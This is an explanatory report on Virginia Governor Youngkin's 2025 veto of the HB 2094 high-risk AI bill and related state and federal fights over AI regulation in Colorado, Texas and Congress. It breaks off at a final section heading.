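# Glenn Youngkin's veto of HB 2094 and the fight over state AI laws

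## What did Youngkin veto, and why was it read as a setback for state AI laws?

House Bill 2094 (HB 2094), the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a Virginia bill to regulate AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. The General Assembly passed it in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025. If he had signed it, Virginia would have become the second American state, after Colorado, with a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. This is unlawful unfavourable treatment of people in a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. Congress had not passed such a law, and supporters were trying to get one passed state by state.

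Youngkin, a Republican and former private-equity executive, was governor from January 2022 to January 2026. In 2025 Democrats held narrow majorities in both houses, and he vetoed 157 of that session's bills, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025).

HB 2094, sponsored by Democratic Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, passed narrowly at every stage. The House of Delegates passed it 51 to 47 on 4 February, the Senate 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted the Senate's rewritten version 52 to 46 a day later, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2025). Overriding a Virginia governor's veto takes two thirds of the members present in each house. On 2 April the House sustained the veto.

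### What the bill required

The text that reached Youngkin, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), put duties on businesses that make or substantially modify AI systems (developers) and those that use them to make decisions about people (deployers). The duties applied only to high-risk systems, meaning those intended to make a consequential decision by themselves or to be a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to release from prison or court supervision, education, employment, financial services, health care, housing, insurance, marital status or legal services. The bill protected Virginia residents acting for themselves or their households. Public bodies had no duties, because the definition of a "person" left out governments, so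 the bill would probably have covered few decisions about release from prison or court supervision.

The bill required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect those residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A business that followed the bill's detailed rules was presumed to have taken such care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption in court. The rules for developers were mostly about documents. Developers had to give each deployer a statement covering the system's intended uses, its known limits and discrimination risks, how they had tested it, what they had done to reduce the risks, and how to monitor it in use.

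The bill required more of deployers. They had to have a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment (a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards) before first using the system and before using a significant update. They had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, what it measured and how it affected the decision. If the decision went against someone and used personal data that the person had not supplied directly, the deployer also had to give the main reasons, name the type and source of the data, and let the person correct errors and appeal. A human had to review the appeal where that was "technically reasonable and practicable".

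The bill listed nineteen technologies that could never count as high-risk, from spreadsheets to chatbots with an acceptable-use policy. It also exempted insurers under existing state supervision and many uses of AI by health-care providers. The clause for banks is unfinished. It exempts any bank whose regulator has published guidance on high-risk AI "and such guidance or regulations", then ends mid-sentence. Colorado's equivalent clause also requires the guidance to be at least as strict as the act itself.

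Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and people harmed by a violation could not sue under it. The bill set penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the violation was wilful, plus legal costs. A business had a defence if it found its own violation, fixed it within 45 days and told the attorney general. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next for State-Level AI Legislation?*, a review from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the maximum penalty minuscule for a company such as OpenAI. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that each violation counted separately. If a court had treated 5,000 wrongly handled applicants as 5,000 violations, penalties could have reached $5 million even at the lower maximum of $1,000 each. The bill's duties were to start on 1 July 2026.

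### How it differed from the Colorado AI Act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a similar AI act on 17 May 2024. It had a start date of 1 February 2026, but Colorado replaced it before it took effect. Like HB 2094, the 2024 text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), includes requirements for reasonable care, developer documents, impact assessments, notice, and appeal, and lets only the attorney general enforce them. Where the details differ, HB 2094 is mostly less strict.

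| | HB 2094 (Virginia) | Colorado AI Act as signed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI output | Must be the "principal basis" of the decision | Must assist the decision and be able to alter it |
| Decisions | Access to nine things, including parole and marital status | Access to eight things, including essential government services, and also their cost and terms |
| Impact assessment | Before first use and before a significant update | At least yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
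| Reasons and appeal | Only if the decision used personal data from beyond the person concerned | After any adverse decision |
| Discrimination found in use | No duty to report it | Report to the attorney general within 90 days |
| Exempt technologies | Exempt whatever their use | Exempt unless they make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in them |
| Small firms | No exemption | Partial exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees |

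The first row matters most, as a hiring example shows. Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for one job. Its software scores and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications, interviews five people and hires one.

Colorado's act would have applied to the ranking. It defines a "substantial factor" as an AI output that "assists in making a consequential decision" and can alter the outcome. The ranking does both, since a slightly higher score would have given the applicant in twenty-first place a chance.

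Virginia's bill used the same phrase, "substantial factor", but also required the output to be the "principal basis" of the decision. That meant using it without human review, oversight, involvement or intervention, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". The recruiter read 20 files and chose among them, so for those 20 people the employer could say that a human had decided. The 280 whose files nobody opened would have a better case, because the score alone ended their chances. But the bill excluded any system intended for "a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision", and the employer could argue that sorting files for a recruiter was such a task. If the software had read only the CVs that applicants sent in, the employer would not have owed rejected applicants reasons or an appeal.

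The bill probably covered job applicants, although it excluded people acting "in a commercial or employment context". Ogletree Deakins reasoned that someone looking for work acts for personal reasons and not on behalf of a business. The bill was less likely to cover existing employees, whose performance an employer might track with the same kind of software.

### The reasons Youngkin gave

Youngkin did not reveal his view of the bill until the deadline, when he explained his veto in a one-page statement, the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025). He wrote that his administration had helped to launch 10,000 startups and had added thousands of technology jobs, and that the bill would undermine this progress and harm jobs, investment and the supply of new technology. He did not estimate the harm. The bill's wording also weakens part of his claim, because its duties applied to systems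 offered or used in Virginia, wherever the developer had its offices. A Richmond startup that moved to Tennessee would still have had to comply when selling to Virginians, as would its Tennessee rivals. The worry about supply is more plausible, since a small vendor might well decide that one state's customers did not justify the paperwork.

He also argued that many existing laws already deal with discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had made the same argument in a letter of 19 February urging a veto, and had complained that nobody had checked how the bill fitted with the Virginia Human Rights Act. The argument is largely right about what is forbidden, because HB 2094 defined algorithmic discrimination as treatment that was already "unlawful". But the bill added a duty to look for discrimination beforehand and to tell people that software had played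 a part. A discrimination claim normally starts with somebody who suspects discrimination, and an applicant screened out by a ranking program may never learn that the program was used.

The statement's third complaint, that the bill set a "rigid framework" for a fast-moving industry, fits the text less well. Reasonable care is a flexible standard. The bill also presumed that a system met its related requirements if it conformed to the latest version of the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or to an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Both documents can be updated without a vote by Virginia's legislature. But the bill fixed its definitions and its list of exempt technologies in statute and, unlike Colorado's act, gave the attorney general no power to write rules.

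Youngkin had the stronger argument on small firms. He wrote that the bill would most burden companies without large legal departments, and it had no exemption for them. The U.S. Chamber contrasted the bill with Virginia's consumer privacy law, which does have one. R Street Institute's *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* predicted that only the largest technology companies would be able to afford compliance. CSIS thought the bill's duties were light overall but agreed that it put too much of the burden on deployers, who are usually smaller than developers and know less about AI. The bill's only concession was to require the attorney general to consider a firm's size when deciding whether to give it time to fix a violation.

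But Youngkin could easily have proposed the missing exemption. A Virginia governor can return a bill with suggested amendments, and he did so with 160 others that session. Andrews reported for a privacy professionals' association, in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, that Maldonado had told colleagues she was open to further changes. Youngkin proposed no amendments to HB 2094. He seems to have objected to this kind of law, and an exemption for small employers would not have resolved that objection.

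Youngkin accepted some rules on AI. In January 2024 he had signed Executive Order 30, which set standards for the state's own use of AI and came with a proposed $600,000 for pilot projects, according to the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The order required the state's information technology agency to draw up ethical guidelines, approval processes and disclaimers for AI-generated output, as summarized in *Governor Youngkin's Executive Order on AI* from Virginia's community colleges (VCCS). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network of state legislators, praised the order in *Breaking Down Virginia Gov. Youngkin's New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* for leaving private firms alone. Maldonado found the order useful, but she said she wanted requirements "that don't expire depending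 on who's in office", a remark repeated in the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025).

Another bill of the 2025 session, HB 1642, barred officials from making an AI tool's recommendation the sole basis for decisions on matters such as detention before trial, sentencing and parole. Youngkin returned it with amendments that, according to the Division of Legislative Services' summary, clarified the wording on the human decision-maker and removed a clause that opened the use of such tools to legal challenge. In July 2025 he ordered the use of AI agents to review the state's regulations, which WSLS's *Governor Youngkin issues executive order launching agentic artificial intelligence empowered statewide regulatory* (2025) described as the first effort of its kind. He was willing to regulate government's use of AI and keen to expand it, whereas HB 2094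 would have regulated private business.

### What the bill would have cost

The veto statement gave no cost figure, but opponents of the bill did. The most widely repeated estimate came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that campaigned for the veto. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, that by the coalition's analysis compliance could cost the state's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs at each model update. He also warned that Virginia might go "from an AI hub into a ghost town". CIO Dive, a trade publication, repeated the $290 million figure and dated the analysis to February 2025.

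After the veto, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, credited the same coalition with an estimate of nearly $30 million in costs to AI developers. The National Law Review then attributed "nearly $30 million" to unnamed "industry analysts", although the figure goes back to that one coalition, which opposed the bill. The coalition's two figures differ tenfold. One may cover only developers and the other everyone who builds or uses AI, or somebody may have dropped a digit.

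The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), another opponent, warned in January that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year. That range is too wide to be much use in estimating what a typical firm would pay, and the warning came before the Senate rewrote the bill.

The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) estimated that enforcement would cost the state $425,475 a year from the 2027 fiscal year, enough for two assistant attorneys general and one senior paralegal or investigator. This is the cost to taxpayers, not to businesses, but it suggests that the state expected three people to monitor all the covered lenders, landlords and employers in Virginia.

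### Setback, turning point or lucky escape

On the day of the veto, many observers thought it mattered beyond Virginia. *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025), published by the state legislative news outlet Pluribus News, called it a setback for state efforts to put guardrails on the industry and described HB 2094 as the year's first major test of sweeping AI regulation. The article gave one state this much weight because of a precedent in privacy law. Nineteen states had passed consumer privacy laws by then, and most followed an industry-approved framework that Virginia enacted first, in 2021. Virginia might have done the same for AI by offering other legislatures a milder version of Colorado's act. Ten days before the veto, the Republican sponsor of a similar bill in Texas had replaced it with a much narrower one. Pluribus News concluded that a Republican version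 of the Colorado law was now unlikely to take hold.

R Street, by contrast, welcomed the same two events as "a potentially important turning point". Its senior fellow Adam Thierer had been among the loudest critics of these bills, warning of a "woke AI train" in the states. The institute traced the bills to a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states who were trying to agree on a common text, and it hoped other legislatures would now abandon this approach.

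Several consumer groups also welcomed the veto of HB 2094, but because they thought the bill was too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America had written to Virginia's senators in February to oppose it unless it was amended. Their letter, EPIC (2025), objected to the narrow definition of "substantial factor", the presumptions in favour of business, the exclusion of workers and the lack of a right to sue. In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), EPIC said it was "pleased" by the result. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Pluribus News that many companies could have evaded the law and that legislators should aim higher. If other states were likely to use Virginia's text as a template, a weak bill was worth stopping. Andrews reported that the amended version had industry support too, from Verizon and the Broadband Association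 of Virginia.

Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, rejected the idea of a trend. "I don't think the sands are shifting," he told Pluribus News, adding that industry had tried to create that impression. He blamed the year's failures on short sessions and budget crises, and said strong bills were still pending in California, Massachusetts and New York.

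Democrats controlled both houses of Virginia's legislature and passed the bill on party lines, so CSIS was wrong to attribute the veto partly to the state's "Republican majority". CSIS also blamed the Trump administration's hostility to regulation, and Youngkin's own words give that explanation some support. He wrote that the bill risked "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off". Six weeks earlier, in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The two men used similar language, but that doesn't show that anyone in Washington asked for the veto.

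What happened in other states gives Scherer's explanation some support. Pluribus News, using tracking by the government affairs firm MultiState, listed sixteen states with algorithmic discrimination bills in 2025. When Youngkin acted, the bills in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont had already died or looked dead, so his veto cannot have killed them. Connecticut had come closest to following Colorado. A version of its bill had failed in 2024, and soon after Youngkin's veto, the 2025 version was under threat of a veto from Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat. Connecticut's Senate still passed the bill in May 2025, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended in June.

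## How did Colorado and Texas cut back their own AI rules?

The sponsor of the Texas bill cut it back ten days before Youngkin's veto, and Colorado replaced its act nearly fourteen months after the veto. Neither state's new law requires private businesses to check the software they use for discrimination. But Colorado's law gives people much more information about a decision than the Texas law does, and more ways to challenge it.

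### The Texas rewrite

In December 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, introduced HB 1709, the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). He wanted to give other conservative states "a red state model" for AI law. He had worked with the multistate group of lawmakers, led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney, a Democrat, that was behind the Colorado-style bills.

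HB 1709 would have put much the same duties on developers and deployers as HB 2094, including reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025), HB 1709 would have required annual impact assessments. Unlike Virginia's bill, it had a broad exemption for small businesses.

That did not satisfy free-market and libertarian groups. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reports that they attacked the bill as a "blue-state model that hampers innovation". Businesses complained that the requirements were vague and too broad. In February Capriglione was still defending the bill, saying Texans had valid reasons to demand accountability over bias and censorship. On 14 March 2025 he abandoned it and filed HB 149 under the same name.

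The new bill did not mention high-risk systems. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) found that Capriglione had removed all the substantive duties on developers, deployers and distributors, including the impact assessments. He limited two of HB 1709's general bans to government: one on "social scoring", meaning rating people by their behaviour or characteristics, and one on identifying individuals from biometric data. The new bill also removed the planned state AI council's power to make rules and the exemption for small businesses, though it imposed far fewer duties than HB 1709.

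Capriglione also added a ban on AI systems that discriminate against political viewpoints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of HB 1709, praised the rewrite as a "sensible course correction" but had concerns about its rules on content moderation. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University said the Supreme Court had more or less rejected such content moderation rules. He also thought the new bill was far more minimalist on safety. Before passing the bill, the legislature dropped the ban on viewpoint discrimination and a right to appeal harmful AI decisions.

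Youngkin's veto cannot have prompted the rewrite, which came first. Capriglione told IAPP (2025), the privacy professionals' association, that he had listened to industry and had not wanted to be "overburdensome". He did not mention Virginia. MultiState's analysts mentioned the veto in June, but only as political background.

### What the Texas law does

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), or TRAIGA, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main rules for private business prohibit developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the sole intent of violating someone's constitutional rights. They also ban systems made solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, and chatbots designed to hold sexual conversations while posing as children.

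The ban on discrimination applies only to someone who develops or deploys a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group whatever the purpose, does not by itself prove that intent. The ban exempts insurers already subject to rules against unfair discrimination, and it treats federally insured banks as compliant if they obey banking law.

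In the earlier hiring example, software ranks 300 job applicants and the employer's recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. Suppose half the applicants are women, but only three women reach the top 20 because the software has learned from the firm's past hires to mark down gaps in employment. The employer did not want this result and never checked for it.

Under TRAIGA, the attorney general could not win a case on those numbers alone. The employer has no duty to assess the software or to tell applicants about it. HB 1709 would have required a yearly assessment from all but exempt small firms, and that assessment might have revealed the gap. A rejected woman may still have a claim under existing employment law, but she might never suspect it. If the employer found the gap and kept using the ranking, the evidence of intent would be stronger, though knowing about the gap is not the same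 as intending it.

Government bodies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if it is obvious, and may not use AI for harmful social scoring. They may not use it to identify individuals from biometric data without consent if doing so would infringe their rights. Health-care providers, public or private, must tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

TRAIGA also lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months while the state waives certain other laws and licensing requirements. The state cannot waive TRAIGA's own bans. Companies in the testing programme must report every quarter on performance, risks and consumer feedback, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

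Only the attorney general can bring a case under TRAIGA, though other state agencies can then punish businesses they license. The attorney general must give a business 60 days to fix a violation before suing. After that, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that could have been fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that could not. The maximum under HB 2094 would have been $10,000. A business has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing or feedback, or through internal review while following a recognised risk framework.

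Capriglione gave IAPP the example of an insurer that could be liable for each of 5,000 homeowners its AI tool wrongly refused to cover. At the lowest penalty for violations that cannot be fixed, the total would be $400 million. But the example is a poor one for discrimination complaints, because the act exempts most insurers from its ban on discrimination, and a software error alone would not show intent anyway.

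Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected the law to expose many companies to investigation but few to punishment. After a single unsworn complaint through its website, the attorney general's office can demand details of a system's purpose, data, performance and safeguards. The office can therefore obtain some of the information that an impact assessment would have contained, but only after somebody complains.

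Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025, six months before it took effect. Congress was then considering a ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and states that ignored it would lose federal money. Abbott wrote that he was signing because nobody yet knew what federal law would say. If it did ban enforcement, he would tell state agencies to do whatever was needed to protect federal funding, which meant he was prepared to stop enforcing the act.

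Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to IAPP that Texas might have scaled the law back partly to placate federal lawmakers. Capriglione opposed the moratorium and said that most of the work on TRAIGA came before Congress proposed it. He had made the main cuts by mid-March, which supports his account.

### Two years of delay in Colorado

When Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, he wrote that he did so "with reservations". According to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, he objected that the act created a complex compliance regime, risked a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation and competition, and needed refinement before it took effect. Youngkin made a similar argument about innovation when he vetoed HB 2094 ten months later, but Polis signed his state's bill and asked the legislature to repair it.

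Revising Colorado's act took two years. A state task force failed to find changes that all sides could accept, and attempts to amend the act in the 2025 regular session also failed. That May, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, three of the state's members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked legislators to delay the act until January 2027, as xAI (2026) recounted in a lawsuit challenging the act. The legislature did not delay it that spring.

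Polis then called a special session for August 2025, partly to reconsider the act. Legislators proposed four amendments but could not agree on any, according to HR Dive (2025). They settled for moving the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Polis signed the delay on 28 August.

That autumn Polis convened a new working group, which unanimously backed a replacement framework in March 2026. The framework dropped bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk, and relied instead on telling people when AI was used. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that, according to the governor's office, both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it.

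There is no evidence that lawmakers in Colorado or Texas cited Virginia's veto as a reason for cutting back their rules. In Colorado, the main complaints about the rules predated the veto.

### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to stop the act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) lists six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The company argued that the act would force developers to replace the pursuit of truth with Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

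The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. This was the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law. An executive order from December 2025 had directed the department to challenge such laws. The department argued that the act itself caused discrimination. It said deployers would feel pressure to adjust their systems by race or sex, because they had to watch for unequal results and correct them before any court had found a violation.

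This argument has some merit, because an employer must compare the results for women and men to learn whether a ranking disadvantages women. But the act required reasonable care, not equal results. An employer could also respond to a gap by removing a poor measure, such as a penalty for career breaks, without giving women extra points.

No judge has ruled on these arguments. On the day the Justice Department joined, all three parties asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might soon replace the act. Weiser said in the joint motion, quoted by StateScoop (2026), that he did not intend to enforce the act or any replacement until he had finished writing rules for it. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on 27 April. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) described this as a federal court blocking the act, but the judge only approved what Colorado's attorney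 general had agreed to.

The lawsuit probably hurried the legislature, but the working group had already published its framework three weeks before xAI sued. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, told Bloomberg that leaving a complicated bill until the end of the session was "par for the course". Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the date he had asked for a year earlier.

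### What Colorado kept

SB 26-189 regulates "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists ranking people as an example, so the employer's software would probably count. The table compares what a large private employer would owe its job applicants under each law.

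| | Colorado AI Act (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) | TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No duty beyond existing law | Ban on intentional discrimination |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Notice that the employer uses such software | Required | Required | Not required |
| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons, the AI's contribution and the data sources | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days | Not required |
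| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human review of a rejection | Yes | Where commercially reasonable | No |
| Time to fix a violation before a lawsuit | Not guaranteed | Usually 60 days, until 2030 | 60 days |

In Colorado, a woman whom the software ranks twenty-first would learn that software had influenced her rejection. If it had misread her CV and invented a five-year gap, she could have the dates corrected. If the gap was real, she could not have her score corrected, because the law does not let people correct scores or opinions. She could also ask for a person to reconsider her application. The reviewer would need the authority to change the decision and would have to look at the evidence rather than simply defer to the score. But an employer with 280 unread applications might say that reviewing them all was not commercially reasonable.

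The law also does not require anyone to count how many women reached the top 20. One applicant's notice and appeal would not reveal that pattern, but an impact assessment might have. Davis Wright Tremaine called the abandoned assessments and risk programmes burdensome. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC called them important safety and testing requirements. It also criticized the new law for exempting many of the industries likely to use such software and for giving people no right to sue under it.

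Existing civil rights law still applies. When AI leads to a successful discrimination claim, SB 26-189 requires courts to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault. A developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the system in a way it was not meant to be used. A contract cannot shift liability for one party's own discrimination to the other, which could help small deployers whose suppliers might otherwise insist on such a contract.

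The new law is broader than the old one in one respect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that it applies to organizations of any size, whereas the 2024 act partly exempted small deployers. The remaining duties are lighter, but small landlords and employers will have to meet them.

### Rules without enforcement

Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026. They set out when software materially influences a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. For employers, they also cover what to tell a rejected applicant and which records to keep, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). The law firm thought the draft rules went well beyond the statute.

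The office released a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Business groups still wanted more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this would not bind future decisions. The request has some merit because the final rules would probably appear only shortly before businesses had to follow them. At the hearing, EPIC argued for stronger rules, and filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay.

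The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in April, gives businesses more protection than the attorney general's promise. It is not limited to xAI, and it also covers any replacement law enacted in the 2026 session. xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. Weiser may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated a deadline of 11 June for xAI's motion, but that date counts from the signing of the law. By mid-November xAI had filed no such motion.

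If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to file. An employer that rejects an applicant on 2 January without the required notice will break the law, but under the current order the attorney general could never pursue that violation, and the applicant has no right to sue over it. EPIC thought SB 26-189 might make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it removed many of the provisions at issue. McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too, and thought their free-speech argument against compulsory disclosures could affect AI laws in other states. xAI has already tried to stop a California law on disclosing training data. The trial court refused an injunction and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

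## Did Washington stop states from regulating AI?

By early December 2026, no federal law had stopped states from regulating AI. Republicans in Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to pass one. President Donald Trump then signed an executive order threatening to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. The order didn't cancel any state laws, but it gave state legislators a financial reason not to pass new ones.

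### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025, two months after Youngkin's veto, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill, *H.R. 1*, by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a moratorium that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The text bars only enforcement, although IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* described the moratorium as a ban on enacting such laws too.

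The House's broad definition of automated decision systems covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter would have met this definition. If Youngkin had signed HB 2094 and the House text had become law in July 2025, Virginia's attorney general could not have enforced the state law until July 2035. The moratorium would also have blocked the Colorado AI Act and the penalties in TRAIGA.

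The House exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties. It apparently also meant to exempt laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology doing the same job. But the drafters joined these conditions with "and", so the text, read literally, exempted a civil law only if it both made AI easier to deploy and placed no special requirements on it. An ordinary consumer protection law would have failed the first condition. A state could have argued that such a law did not regulate AI, but it might have had to do so in court.

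### Why the Senate turned to broadband money

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so they put the moratorium in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd rule restricts provisions in such bills that have little to do with the budget, and waiving it takes 60 votes, as the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explained. The House's plain ban would probably have broken that rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

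Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal grants. His version, released on 5 June, used the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which funds the expansion of internet access. The proposal added $500 million for AI infrastructure, and states that wanted a share would have to pause their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

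Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the condition reached much further. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), she accused Cruz of holding all $42 billion "hostage". The lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) also concluded that a court would most likely read the text as affecting the whole program. Cruz's office replied that the new money was optional and that only states that took it could lose other BEAD funds.

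Both sides had a point. The last version of the text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have let the Commerce Department cancel "grant funds awarded" to a state that took new money and then enforced its AI laws, and it did not limit the penalty to the new money. The new money, $500 million, was little more than 1% of the existing program, so a state would have risked a large grant to gain a small one. But a state could have refused the new money and kept its laws. Cantwell's office doubted that states would be free to refuse, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to approve their broadband plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

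The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, first cleared Cruz's version and then reopened her review. On 27 June she accepted it on condition that the pause applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

### A patchwork of laws or no law at all

Supporters of the moratorium mainly argued that different rules in every state would be costly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating interstate commerce. The Senate Commerce Committee's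 *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes similar arguments from national associations of manufacturers and retailers. Supporters also feared that state rules would hold American firms back in competing with China.

Differences between state laws could impose real costs on companies. If Youngkin had signed HB 2094, a company selling the same ranking software in Colorado and Virginia would have had to apply two different tests of whether the software was a "substantial factor" in a decision. But in mid-2025 a patchwork of broad laws of this kind was still mostly a prediction, because only Colorado had enacted one and it had not taken effect. Later laws would have differed less if the multistate group of lawmakers had agreed on a common text.

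Opponents objected that Congress would suspend state protections without replacing them. The moratorium contained no federal standard and set no deadline for writing one. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and on the copying of people's voices and likenesses, while states had acted. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned against the moratorium, reported that 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators had signed a letter opposing it. Cantwell said forty state attorneys general also opposed it.

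### The Republican governors

The moratorium divided Republicans. On 27 June Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it. The 17 were a majority of the country's Republican governors, according to PBS. In their letter, the Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of Trump's bill but warned that the moratorium threatened to undo the states' work to protect people from the misuse of AI.

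Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists the states whose governors signed the letter, and Virginia is not among them. Youngkin's absence does not show that he supported the moratorium. Neither does his veto of HB 2094, because a governor can reject a state AI bill and still want the state to make that choice for itself. Abbott, who had promised to protect federal funding when he signed TRAIGA, did not sign the letter either.

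### The 99 to 1 vote

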